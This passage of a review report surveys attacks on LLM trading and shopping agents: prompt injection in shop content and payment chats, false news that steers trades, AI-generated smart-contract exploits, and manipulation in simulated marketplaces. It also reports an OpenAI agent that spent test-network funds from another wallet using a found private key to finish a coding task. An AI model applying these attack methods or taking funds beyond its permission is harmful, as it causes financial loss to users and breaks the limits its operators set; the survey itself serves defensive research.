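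Shopping agents face a similar problem to agents that look for new tokens, because they choose products using text that sellers and strangers wrote. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced StakeBench, a set of 264 attacks in a simulated online shop. The researchers ran each attack three times on every combination of two browser agents (NanoBrowser and BrowserUse) and two models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Attacks hidden in shop content, such as reviews and product details, succeeded in 41.7% to 68.6% of runs. GPT-5 judged which attacks had succeeded, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers about 91% of the time.

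Attacks worked best when the injected request was close to what the user wanted. If the injected text promoted another product in the same category, BrowserUse bought it in 70.8% of runs and NanoBrowser in 79.2%. For a product in a different category, the rates fell to about 30%. By analogy, a trading agent looking for a new token may be easier to steer towards the wrong token than into sending its funds to a stranger. Buying the wrong token would also be harder to notice. In StakeBench, attacks that harmed the user succeeded about half the time, but fewer than 19% of those runs seriously disrupted the user's original task.

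Some agents failed to reach the hostile text. The success rate of one type of attack on BrowserUse rose from 70.8% to 97.2% when the researchers started the agent on the page with the injection. Wang and colleagues infer that agents that navigate better might be attacked more often because they would reach the text more reliably. But the models they tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at recognising the text when they reach it.

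*Agent Money Benchmark*, by Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), covers the leading models of late 2026. Twelve models bought financial data with small amounts of real USDC from simulated sellers, some of which were dishonest. The dishonest sellers used tactics such as asking for payment twice or quoting more than the listed price, but did not try to override the agents' instructions. Agents paid twice for the same data in 52 of 108 cases and accepted inflated quotes in 60 of 343.

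The models performed very differently. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra made no payment errors and failed only one task in 80. On the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, GPT-6 Astra passed all of them and the weaker GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Model choice therefore matters, but owners whose trading agents call a model every few minutes have a reason to choose a cheap one. Chen and colleagues ran each task once per model, and they work for BlockRun, which sells access to these models.

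### Safeguards missing from academic designs

Developers who build a trading agent often start from a published design. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 such designs from academic papers and checked the code of the seven that had released it. They found that:

- no paper describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond;
- no paper describes both recording where information came from and confirming it with another source before trading;
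- none of the seven code releases enforces a loss limit or a maximum position size outside the model;
- two of the releases run code written by the model without isolating it from the rest of the computer.

The lack of a halt mechanism matters because these systems can be slow. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration. If an owner discovered that an agent was acting on injected text and had to stop it through the model, the agent could make several more trades first.

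The review rates three designs, TradingGPT, FinMem and TradingGroup, as high risk for memory injection because they save what they learn and reuse it in later decisions. It rates three others as low risk only because they have no long-term memory. Designs received full credit in only nine of 75 security ratings, always because they lacked the component an attacker would target. Adding memory or live trading to one of these designs would remove that protection.

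These ratings describe papers and code rather than deployed systems. None of the seven releases can place an order, so none could lose money until somebody connected it to an exchange, and that person might also add limits. The DXRG tournament, for example, enforced size and slippage limits in ordinary software. The ratings also involve judgement. When Wang and Saxena had a language model repeat the assessment, its answers differed from theirs on 53% of the judgements.

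### From success rates to money lost

The expected loss from an attack depends on three numbers:

expected loss = attempts that reach the agent × success rate × amount lost per success

Experiments usually measure only the success rate, but even a low rate may be dangerous because attempts can cost almost nothing. Hostile emails succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in one of 50 cases. If each new email independently had a 2% chance of working, an attacker would need to send about 35 to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

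Real attempts are not independent, however. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to trick a simulated bank's payment agent, then replayed them on 14 models. In settings where the agent was allowed to pay only certain recipients, it paid a forbidden one in 140 of 76,842 runs without a guard, or 0.18%. All 140 came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and nearly half came from a single session. Most attackers would therefore have gained nothing by repeating their attacks, while a few had found something that worked.

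Like the false memories in ElizaOS, the most successful attacks misled the agent about what had already happened, making it believe that it had checked the recipient. They accounted for 112 of the 140 forbidden payments and succeeded in 7.7% of the runs that replayed the full conversation, about 40 times the overall rate of 0.18%. The overall rate therefore understates the danger from a skilled attacker. Uchibeke's company makes a guard for payment agents, so it would benefit from a high rate and has no obvious reason to understate it.

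Few of the attacks worked on several models. When Uchibeke replayed the full conversations, 73 of 2,809 attacks succeeded against at least one model, and none against more than five. Uchibeke concludes that switching models would probably stop a known attack but would not protect against attacks in general. Other attacks transfer between models much better. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which attacks refined by trial and error succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and against Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

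New models arrive every few months and can make both an attacker's work and a developer's security tests obsolete. An owner who switches to a newer or cheaper model cannot assume that the old success rate still applies. The group-chat fault in OpenClaw would remain after such a switch because it lies in the software around the model.

The amount lost in each successful attack depends mostly on the agent's permissions. The transfer of at least $150,000 from Grok's wallet would have counted as one success in these experiments, the same as the $2 that ElizaOS sent. Counting a false memory as one success may also understate the damage, because the memory can redirect every later transfer until someone finds it.

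## Experiments with false market information

Unlike a planted command, an invented report that a company has lost its largest customer doesn't conflict with the owner's orders, because the owner wants the agent to trade on news. The agent therefore lacks the conflict that might lead it to reject a command. To discover that the report is false, it would need a source that the attacker doesn't control.

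False news can also mislead people and older trading programs. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in market value. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) argues that LLM agents make such attacks easier because an agent may act on a post from an account that nobody has reason to trust.

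### False news compared with planted instructions

Wang and Saxena tested a simple agent that makes each decision in a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model received price data and technical indicators for one stock, the agent's holdings and cash, some news, and instructions to follow price trends. It responded with a decision to buy, sell or hold, and a number of shares. The researchers collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, using historical prices and no real money.

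An attack counted as successful if the agent chose a different action or number of shares than it did without the attack. The decision never changed in 150 repeated runs with no attack, so random variation cannot explain the results for this model.

False information changed 62% of decisions in 3,750 runs, while planted instructions changed 14% in 3,000 runs. A quarter of the instruction tests tried to make the agent misuse tools, but the agent had no tools. Excluding those tests, the rate for instructions was 16%. The least effective of five kinds of false information worked in 51% of runs, compared with 23% for the most effective kind of instruction.

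This measure counts any change as a success, including one the attacker did not want. But in another 990 runs with invented events, the agent changed its decision 543 times, and 87% of these changes were to the trade that the false report encouraged. In most of the other 13%, the agent cancelled a planned purchase after bad news.

Surface signs of credibility strongly influenced the agent. One false report that had always misled the agent stopped doing so when the researchers removed these signs but kept the claim the same. That test used one stock and five runs per wording, so it shows that presentation can matter but not how much it usually does. The agent did check which company a report was about, and reports that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions.

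The gap between 62% and 14% may not apply to other agents. Attacks on crypto agents usually try to make them send money to a stranger, which the tested agent could not do because it could only trade stocks. In the main tests, the attacker's text was also labelled as adversarial, which may have weakened instructions more than news. Wang and Saxena report no test of unlabelled instructions.

### Prior position and model size

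The agent was easier to influence when it had no trade planned. False information changed 68% of its decisions on the ten stocks it would otherwise not have traded, and 48% on the five it was about to buy. But the two groups contained different stocks, and the share of decisions changed ranged from 34% to 87% across individual stocks, so something other than the agent's plans may explain part of the difference.

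When the agent already owned the stock, false information changed none of its decisions. This is not good evidence that the agent resists false information, because it would have sold even without the false bad news.

Telling the agent to trade cautiously reduced the attack's average success rate on five stocks from 70% under aggressive instructions to 28%. The rate fell to zero on three stocks but stayed at 70% on the two that the agent planned to buy.

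To see whether better models resist false information, the researchers repeated five of the strongest attacks on five stocks:

| Model | All five attacks | Two false reports of a specific event | False technical indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 43% | 60% |

GPT-4o ignored the false indicators, probably because they contradicted the real ones in its prompt. Nothing in the prompt contradicted the false reports of events, so the model had no basis for rejecting them.

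Wang and Saxena conclude that GPT-5, which reasons before answering, is no safer than GPT-4o. The averages support this, but GPT-5 was much better than the older models at resisting false reports of events, which had been the most effective attack on them. Some of GPT-5's changed decisions may also be ordinary variation. The researchers could not set its temperature, so they used its most common decision in three runs without an attack as the baseline.

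The researchers also tested four models from three companies with the 12 false reports that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored all of the reports when a label marked them as adversarial. When the same reports appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the news, they changed 46% of its decisions and 60% to 72% of the other three models' decisions. A security test that labels the false reports as adversarial can therefore make a vulnerable model look immune.

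### Are cheap models the right ones to test?

Wang and Saxena say they tested mainly cheap, fast models because news loses its trading value within seconds or minutes, a user who follows many stocks needs each decision to cost almost nothing, and existing trading software uses such models.

The argument about speed applies only to agents that race to trade on breaking news. Agents in the DXRG tournament acted about once every five minutes, which is enough time for a slower model. Cost is a better reason, since DXRG's replays showed no clear benefit from a much more expensive model. The third reason is hard to assess without figures on which models people use.

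In their earlier review of academic trading agents, Wang and Saxena gave a fake headline to three low-cost models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold their entire position. They did the same when given the text of an actual hoax from 2000, a false press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. The weakness is therefore not limited to GPT-4o-mini, but neither study tested the leading models of late 2026.

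The choice of assets also limits the results. A model's training data already includes a lot about Apple or Microsoft, and other news outlets would soon contradict a false story about them. An agent might be easier to deceive about a newly created token, which has no such history or coverage, but neither study tested this.

### Why the studies' percentages cannot be ranked

Four other research teams have given trading agents false information, each with a different idea of what the attacker can do.

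In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with access to the operator's system who could replace incoming news, rewrite the agent's instructions or falsify its record of what it owned. Rewriting the instructions cut one agent's return for October 2025 from 7.8% to 0.9%. This is consistent with the low success rate that Wang and Saxena found for planted instructions, because their attacker could only add text to the news, while this one could change the owner's instructions.

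*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking program that makes small changes to real news about Bitcoin. The program tracks how the trading agent's decisions and returns respond, then favours the kinds of change that worked before. It can also alter the agent's prompt to encourage biases such as overconfidence. The attack changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.67%). Without the prompt changes, the rate was 23.33%, so most of the effect came from the false news.

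*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an outsider who plants false articles and posts with an attacker who can change the prompt of one agent in a team. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only post on social media. It sets the share of false posts the agent reads at between 15% and 75%, and does not examine how those posts would reach the agent.

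| Study | Attacker's access | Assets | Measure | Result for false information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Adds text to the news | 15 US stocks | Any change in action or amount | 62% |
| Liu and colleagues | Adds false news, sees the agent's responses, alters its prompt | Bitcoin | Any change in action | 27% |
| Na and colleagues | Replaces 10% of news articles | Bitcoin and four US stocks | Change to the action the attacker wanted | 19–22% |
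| Sua and colleagues | Writes 15–75% of the social media posts the agent reads | Apple stock | Change in one-month return | 0.6–4.4 percentage points lower |
| Yan and colleagues | Replaces news inside the operator's system | About 100 US stocks | One-month return | 5.3%, compared with 11.6% with real news |

Only the first three results are success rates, and the same behaviour would produce different numbers under each definition. Suppose an attacker wants an agent to sell on each of 100 days, and the agent would have sold on 26 anyway. The attack causes 16 more sales and turns 20 planned purchases into decisions to hold. Liu and colleagues would count 36 changes in 100 days, or 36%. Na and colleagues would count 16 successes on the 74 days when the agent was not already selling, or 22%.

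The experiments also used different amounts of false material. In Liu and colleagues' test, 69% of the news the agent retrieved was false. When Na and colleagues raised the share of false articles from 10% to 80%, the success rate of attacks that encouraged buying rose from 19% to 31%. Wang and Saxena compare AutoRedTrader's 26.67% success rate with two of their own reports, which worked on all 15 stocks. The comparison is uneven because 26.67% is an average and those two reports were the best of 25.

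Comparisons within a study are safer, although their results do not always agree from one study to another. Na and colleagues also tested instructions hidden in social media posts. These succeeded in 24% to 30% of cases, slightly more often than false news, though the difference was not statistically clear. The large advantage of false news in Wang and Saxena's experiment therefore does not hold for every agent.

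### Groups of agents and other defences

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents, in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. Wang and Saxena tested three such designs on eight stocks, with 200 attacks on each. A single agent changed its decision in 75% of runs. The rate fell to 28% when a news analyst reported to a risk reviewer, who reported to a trader. It was 9% in a hierarchy, where three analysts reported to an agent that combined their views before the trader decided. It was 74% when three analysts instead debated for two rounds.

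The false claim reached at least one intermediate agent's output in every run, so the hierarchy did not filter it out. The trader received a cautious summary that weighed the claim against other evidence, and usually did not act on the claim. In the debate, the analysts repeated the claim to one another until it looked like a consensus.

An agent that never trades would also resist false news, so the researchers checked whether the hierarchy was just passive. Without an attack, the hierarchy traded as often as the single agent, but each traded only one of the eight stocks. The check therefore cannot rule out that the hierarchy would also ignore important true news.

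Na and colleagues tested a similar design, in which one agent combined three analysts' reports. With GPT-4.1, false news succeeded in 6% of cases when the attacker wanted the agent to sell and 24% when the attacker wanted it to buy. With a Qwen model, it succeeded in 17% and 67% of cases, respectively, though the 67% comes from only 45 cases. The 9% that Wang and Saxena found therefore does not apply to hierarchies in general.

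Majority voting was even less predictable. With GPT-4.1, false news caused a sale in less than 1% of cases but a purchase in 44%. The false news reached only one of three analysts, and that analyst could win the vote only if another already agreed. On 45% of the relevant days, at least one other analyst already favoured buying.

Sua and colleagues found that group designs that made agents weigh conflicting views gave some protection against false, persistently negative posts about Apple. Over one month, the posts reduced a single agent's return by 5 to 6 percentage points, compared with at most 1.3 points for the two group designs intended as defences. A second model gave similar results. Sua and colleagues emphasise the Sharpe ratio, which divides return by volatility, but it is unreliable over a single month. At the lowest level of false posts, their standard group's ratio improved even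 though its return fell.

Wang and Saxena also tested whether a false report is less effective when mixed with other news. In 60 runs, adding as many as 240 ordinary headlines did not reduce its success. The added headlines were general market commentary, so the test does not show what happens when genuine reports contradict the false one.

They argue that a filter that reads only the text of each report cannot solve the problem. A true report and a false one about the same event can have identical wording, so a filter that blocks the false report would also block the true one. A defence needs other information, such as proof of who published the report or confirmation from an independent source. Liu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of recent price movements and what had followed similar periods in the past, which reduced the attack's success rate from 26.67% to 18.33%.

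### A changed decision is not always a loss

Attacks that changed many of an agent's decisions often cost it little money. In 60 days of Bitcoin trading, Liu and colleagues' agent earned 23.5% without false news and 22.3% with it. Three rival attack methods changed 15% to 22% of the agent's decisions, yet its return rose to between 40% and 53%. A few lucky changes can outweigh all the others over such a short period.

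Na and colleagues measured how changing one day's decision affected a $100,000 portfolio. The typical successful attack with false news changed the decision but not what the portfolio held, so it had no effect. Sustained attacks did more damage. Without an attack, the team of agents that decided by majority vote earned 12.3 percentage points more than holding the assets would have. Continuous false news that encouraged buying reduced that lead to 0.3 points.

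Even when an attacker controls what an agent does, whether its trades make money also depends on which way the market moves. Wang and Saxena fed an agent false news for two months in tests on six stocks with a $10,000 account. False good news increased its final balance by an average of $1,309, mostly because one stock rose sharply. False bad news reduced the balance by an average of $309.

Yan and colleagues found that false news greatly reduced returns only for an agent that chose its own tools and steps. They describe a second agent, which followed a fixed sequence, as more stable because it earned 5.8% despite the false news. However, they report no run of that agent with real news for comparison, and in their other tests it earned about 1% without any attack. The fixed sequence did not protect the agent when they falsified its record of its holdings. The record showed that it still owned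 stock, so it kept selling, built up a large bet against a rising market, and lost 61% of the account.

False news is predation only if the attacker also profits from the agent's trade. In Wang and Saxena's tests, each false report that encouraged buying led the agent to commit about $16,000, which is too little to noticeably move the price of a large company's stock. The same order would move the price much further in a small liquidity pool, but none of these experiments measured an attacker's profit.

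### One feed, many agents

Deceiving one agent may earn an attacker almost nothing, but the same false report can reach many agents at no extra cost. Wang and Saxena argue that thousands of agents read the same public feeds and use a few similar models. One false post could then make them all trade in the same direction within seconds. Human traders tend to disagree about a report, so some will take the other side of the trade.

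The paper argues for this danger but does not measure it. Its best evidence is that the same reports influenced models from three companies. In their earlier review, however, Wang and Saxena simulated a market with 400 agents whose decisions followed those of real models. One fake headline crashed the market in every run because every agent sold its whole position at about the same time. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model did prevent the crash.

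Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, provide a more independent test. They looked at the part of each agent's trading that was not a response to the gap between the market price and the asset's true value. If N agents each have a variance of σ² in this part, and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

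Adding more agents reduces the variance from their independent mistakes, which cancel out, but not the variance from mistakes they share. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Shared mistakes accounted for about 0.010 of this, so averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of the variance.

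More capable models also behaved more alike, but models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. If this is right, spreading money across agents from different companies would offer limited protection. The evidence is modest, though, because the 21 pairs compared came from only seven models.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset whose true value they controlled. With neutral commentary, adding LLM traders brought the price closer to the true value. Adding them moved the price further from it when every agent repeatedly read that the asset was worth 25–30% less than it appeared. When LLMs replaced all the random traders, the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The misleading commentary also told agents to trade on the lower value.

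The danger is severe in these simulations because they assume that the agents are alike. Every agent in Ross and colleagues' market used the same model and read the same commentary. The rush into one token in the DXRG tournament shows that real agents can also move together, but those agents shared a model and market data. Robinhood's customers connect different agents with different instructions, and those agents may not check the news at the same time.

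In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions, some of them about herding by AI trading agents. The risk from herding depends partly on how many agents follow the same sources and how much money they control in each asset. Wang and Saxena do not establish how many agents would have to react before an attacker with money to invest could profit.

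## Experiments with AI agents as attackers and as trading opponents

In most experiments described so far, a language model was the target. Researchers have also tested how well AI systems attack, mainly by having them search smart contracts for flaws that would let an outsider take the money they hold. In a smaller group of studies, agents act on both sides of a simulated market, where they buy from one another or bargain over a deal.

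### Finding flaws in smart contracts

Smart contracts are convenient for these tests because researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood on a past date and let a model attack the copy. Nobody loses real money, and researchers can use past prices to calculate what the attack would have earned.

Three tests use contracts that real attackers had already robbed. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) presents A1, a program that gives a language model tools for reading a contract's code and trying out attacks. After a failed attempt, A1 shows the model what went wrong and lets it try again, up to five attempts in all. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench in a research project with Anthropic and published it in December 2025. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and repair flaws as well as exploit them.

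| | A1 | SCONE-bench | CyberChainBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past attacks in the test | 36 | 405 | 541, of which 200 tested exploitation |
| Main result | At least one of six models succeeded on 26 (72%) | At least one of ten models succeeded on 207 (51%) | The best agent captured an average of 43.7% of the original attacker's profit |
| Simulated proceeds | $9.33 million | $550.1 million | $57.4 million |
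| Running cost | $0.01 to $3.59 per run | $1.22 per contract in a separate scan | $2.39 per case for the best agent |
| Were the flaws already public? | Yes | Yes, except in the separate scan | Yes |

The two benchmarks' results are not directly comparable. SCONE-bench counts a contract as exploited if any model succeeded in any of its eight attempts. CyberChainBench scores each attack by the share of the original profit that the agent captured, up to 100%, so its 43.7% is not the share of attacks that worked. The CyberChainBench researchers also told the agents which function contained the flaw and what type of flaw it was. In a separate test without these hints, the best agent identified both correctly in 37.5% of cases.

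Huang and colleagues also ran their main tests with the models' safety filters switched off where possible. An ordinary user might get lower scores, because a model with its filters on could refuse the task. Cheaper models could still score high. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% at $0.37 per case, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45.

A fourth test, EVMbench, comes from OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec. It uses 117 flaws reported in auditing competitions. Huang and colleagues point out that attacks run on blank local blockchains without real balances, so the test produces no estimate of proceeds. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that agents detected up to 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. These results encouraged hopes that AI could soon audit contracts without people. Peng and colleagues object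 that the test covered only 14 combinations of model and software, and that most models ran only in their own developer's software. One of the three works at BlockSec, a blockchain security company with an interest in whether AI can replace human auditors.

### Old flaws and new ones

A model tested on a famous theft may remember published accounts of it instead of finding the flaw. Gervais and Zhou checked for this by removing all the functions from eight contracts and asking the models to identify the flaws. The models usually failed, which suggests that they had needed to read the code. But three models, including both that had exploited the Uranium contract, confidently identified its flaw. Uranium accounts for $8.59 million of A1's $9.33 million in simulated proceeds, so memory may explain most of the proceeds even if it explains few of the successes.

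Recent thefts are a better test because they are less likely to appear in a model's training data. SCONE-bench includes 34 contracts that attackers robbed after the training cutoffs of most tested models. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that amount.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results for 12 thefts from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million in simulated funds, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Anthropic had held the model back from general release, partly because of its skill at developing exploits. Cheng and colleagues expected similarly capable models to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

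They also calculate that the simulated revenue of Anthropic's models had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. This rate is an unreliable basis for a forecast because revenue depends on how much money the contracts held, so one more success on a rich contract can raise a model's total sharply. Success rates are less sensitive to this, but they also rose quickly. Xiao and colleagues found that the share of recent contracts that agents could exploit increased from 2% to 56% within a year.

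### Whether attacks would pay

The simulated proceeds are a poor guide to profit because the researchers selected contracts that they knew had flaws. A real attacker would have to pay to scan many contracts that yield nothing. The simulations leave out other obstacles too. In SCONE-bench, for example, each agent starts with a million units of the blockchain's currency, and no rival can take the money first.

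Xiao and colleagues came closer to real conditions by scanning 2,849 recently created contracts with no known flaws. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two new flaws, which together would have yielded $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so the scan would have made a profit of $218.

Others also found both flaws. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money that one flaw had put at risk and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the other flaw, a thief used it to steal about $1,000.

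Gervais and Zhou built a simple model of this kind of race. Attackers and defenders use the same scanner at the same cost, and each has an equal chance of reaching a flaw first. An attacker keeps everything the contract holds, while a defender reports the flaw for a bounty. The expected profit per scan is:

attacker: ρV/2 − c

defender: ρbV/2 − c

Here ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, V is the amount an attacker could take, b is the bounty as a share of V, and c is the cost of a scan. With ρ at 0.1%, b at 10% and c at $3, attackers break even when V is $6,000, and defenders break even when V is $60,000. If flaws are ten times rarer, both figures are ten times higher.

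The gap also affects how many more scans each side can afford. A $100,000 theft would pay for about 33,000 more scans, compared with about 3,300 for a $10,000 bounty on the same flaw. Gervais and Zhou conclude that attackers would come to dominate unless bounties approached the full value at risk or defence became about ten times cheaper.

SCONE-bench's scan provides a rough check on the model. It found two flaws in 2,849 contracts, a rate of 0.07%, which is close to the assumed 0.1%. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and would have yielded $1,847. If a rival had reached half of the flaws first, the average yield would have been about $920, and the scan would have lost money. But two flaws are too few to establish a typical yield, and one of these contracts had held enough a few months earlier to yield nearly $19,000.

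Scanning is also getting cheaper. Across four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process to produce a working attack fell by about two-thirds in six months. This makes contracts that hold less money worth attacking, but it also lowers costs for defenders and rival attackers.

### Using the same ability for defence

The defenders in Gervais and Zhou's model are outsiders who earn bounties. A developer who scans a contract before launching it is in a much stronger position, because the developer doesn't have to beat attackers to a flaw and protects the full amount. If 0.1% of contracts are vulnerable and a scan costs $3, as before, scanning would be worthwhile for any contract expected to hold more than about $3,000, half the attackers' break-even point, provided the scan reliably found flaws that attackers would otherwise use. Xiao and colleagues designed SCONE-bench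 so that developers can use its agent for these pre-launch scans.

Defending a contract that is already running is harder. Many contracts cannot be changed after launch, and only 94 of CyberChainBench's 541 cases were suitable for testing repairs. In 23.4% of those 94 cases, the best agent's repair stopped the original attack and kept the contract working for ordinary users. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked nearly 99% of attacks, but only 1.1% of its repairs left the contract usable.

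Finding a flaw also does not help if nobody can act on the warning. Xiao and colleagues tried to notify the developers of both contracts in their scan, but one did not reply and the researchers found no way to contact the other.

Speed matters too, but its effect is smaller than it looks in A1's headline numbers. Gervais and Zhou report an 86–89% chance of success when analysis starts as soon as a flaw appears, compared with 6–21% when it starts a week later. The higher range is the chance that the analysis finishes before the historical attack, while the lower range is the chance that it does so and also finds a working exploit. By the second measure, a week's delay lowers o3-pro's chance from 46.5% to 21.0%. About half of the flaws whose history the researchers could reconstruct had existed for more than 24 days before an attack, so defenders often had time to find them.

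### What the contract tests mean for trading agents

All these tests target contracts rather than agents. A trading agent could still lose money in an attack if it had deposited funds in the targeted pool, approved a flawed contract to spend its tokens, or held a token whose price collapsed afterward.

These losses are not predation as defined here, because a human user of the same contract would lose money in the same way. But an agent that looks for new tokens may be more exposed than most users. The contracts in the SCONE-bench scan were recently created tokens with at least $1,000 available for trading, the kind such an agent might buy.

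AI systems could also search for flaws in the contracts that trading bots use. The theft from the sandwich bot Jaredfromsubway shows that such flaws can be valuable, though a person appears to have planned it. But A1 needs published source code, and a bot's operator has little reason to publish it. In about 21% of CyberChainBench's cases, only the contract's compiled code is available. A scanner that reads contracts would still miss mistakes in software that runs elsewhere, such as the program that chooses an agent's trades.

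Gervais and Zhou acknowledge that text in a contract's code could mislead A1 through prompt injection, but leave the problem for later work. Someone could in principle set a trap for AI attackers, much as people have baited sandwich bots.

### A simulated market of buyers and sellers

Experiments in which agents trade with each other are closer to predation between agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. The customer's agent searches for a business, exchanges messages with it, receives an offer and pays. The businesses were fictional restaurants and building contractors, not sellers of financial assets.

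A customer who received everything they asked for gained a fixed value minus the price. A purchase missing any required item or feature was worth nothing, so an agent that chose the wrong business lost the whole payment. When the software gave agents the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves.

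To test manipulation, the researchers gave some businesses deceptive descriptions. They tried false credentials, invented reviews, frightening claims about competitors, and two strengths of prompt injection. The effects varied greatly between models:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of them.
- GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though Gemini was sometimes vulnerable to the stronger injection.
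- GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the manipulative business after a prompt injection. False credentials and reviews also increased these models' payments to such businesses.

The researchers wrote all the deceptive text themselves, so the experiment shows how buyers respond to dishonest sellers but not whether a seller's agent would become dishonest on its own. The agents also did not learn from earlier sales, so a business could not discover that a false claim attracted customers, and a customer could not learn to avoid that business.

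Sellers could also exploit buyers without lying, by answering first. All the models chose the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases. Sonnet 4.5, the model most resistant to deception, always took the first offer in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and argue that sellers would therefore compete on speed instead of price or quality.

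Taking the first offer hurts the customer only when a later one is better. A related test of whether agents favoured businesses at the top of a list used identical businesses. If their offers were also identical, taking the first one did the customer no harm. The bias would matter to a trading agent that asks several dealers for a price, because a fast dealer could quote a poor price and still win the trade. It would matter less in a liquidity pool, where a formula sets the price.

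More choice also made some agents perform worse. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, total customer benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Customers can therefore lose even when no seller exploits their agents, so a market experiment needs a comparison without manipulation before researchers can attribute a loss to predation.

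The models in this experiment are now old. Chen and colleagues tested newer ones in the Agent Money Benchmark, but the dishonest sellers there were also simulated, so it doesn't show whether agents would cheat each other without being told to either.

### Bargaining between stronger and weaker models

A stronger model might negotiate a better deal through skill alone. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested this in a simulated supply chain, where a buyer with private information and a supplier without it could exchange several offers. The study compared the results with those of ideally rational negotiators. More capable models obtained more value and more reliably avoided contracts that would leave their own side worse off than having no deal.

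A weak model loses money by accepting such a contract. But a stronger model's extra gain does not always come from the other side. Two negotiators can have a larger total to share if they reach a deal that others would have missed, or agree before delays reduce its value. To measure exploitation, researchers would have to keep one side's model fixed, vary the strength of its opponent, and check how much the fixed side lost as the opponent improved.

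*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduced CT-Bench, a bargaining test for self-interested agents, and used models of various sizes. The agents cooperated poorly when their positions were unequal, though this result doesn't show how much one agent took from another. The study also let agents negotiate binding contracts to hold each other to an agreement, written either in ordinary language or as code that a computer could check.

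Results on bargaining apply to only some of what trading agents do. An agent that buys from a liquidity pool cannot negotiate the price. The results are more relevant to agents that buy data from other agents or hire them to trade.

### The search for a live case

No autonomous LLM agent is known to have chosen another agent as a target and taken its money in a live market. People have stolen from trading bots, and conventional bots exploit other automated traders. The Grok and Bankrbot theft involved two AI systems, but a person arranged it.

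The case closest to an AI system choosing by itself to take funds involves an OpenAI model that paid for a software test from someone else's wallet. According to Grigera Naón, the model was updating a crypto trading app and had failed to obtain free tokens. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet It Did* (2026) reports that the model then searched 362 wallet addresses and used a private key to spend the funds, which existed only on a test network.

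Nobody had told the model to take the tokens, so the incident is relevant to Marino and Juels' warning that agents may adopt harmful intermediate goals. But its goal was to finish a coding task, not to profit from a trade. The model also did not exploit another agent's behaviour, because anyone with the private key could have spent the funds.

A live case could have gone unrecognised, because blockchain records do not show whether a language model controls a wallet. To confirm one, investigators would need logs from the attacking agent showing that it chose the target itself, and evidence that a model made the victim's trades.

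## Tests of protections for agent wallets and trades

Sandwich attacks, injected instructions and false news cause different kinds of loss, so a protection against one may not work against another. For example, a list of permitted recipients would not stop an agent from buying an overpriced token. The table sorts the main protections by the kind of loss they address.

| Loss | Protection | What can still get through |
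|---|---|---|
| Payment to a stranger | List of permitted recipients | A false invoice from a listed recipient |
| Theft through a token approval | Approvals that end with the trade | Misuse by a contract the owner trusts |
| Trade in a dishonest pool | Check on the value the wallet receives | Small losses repeated many times |
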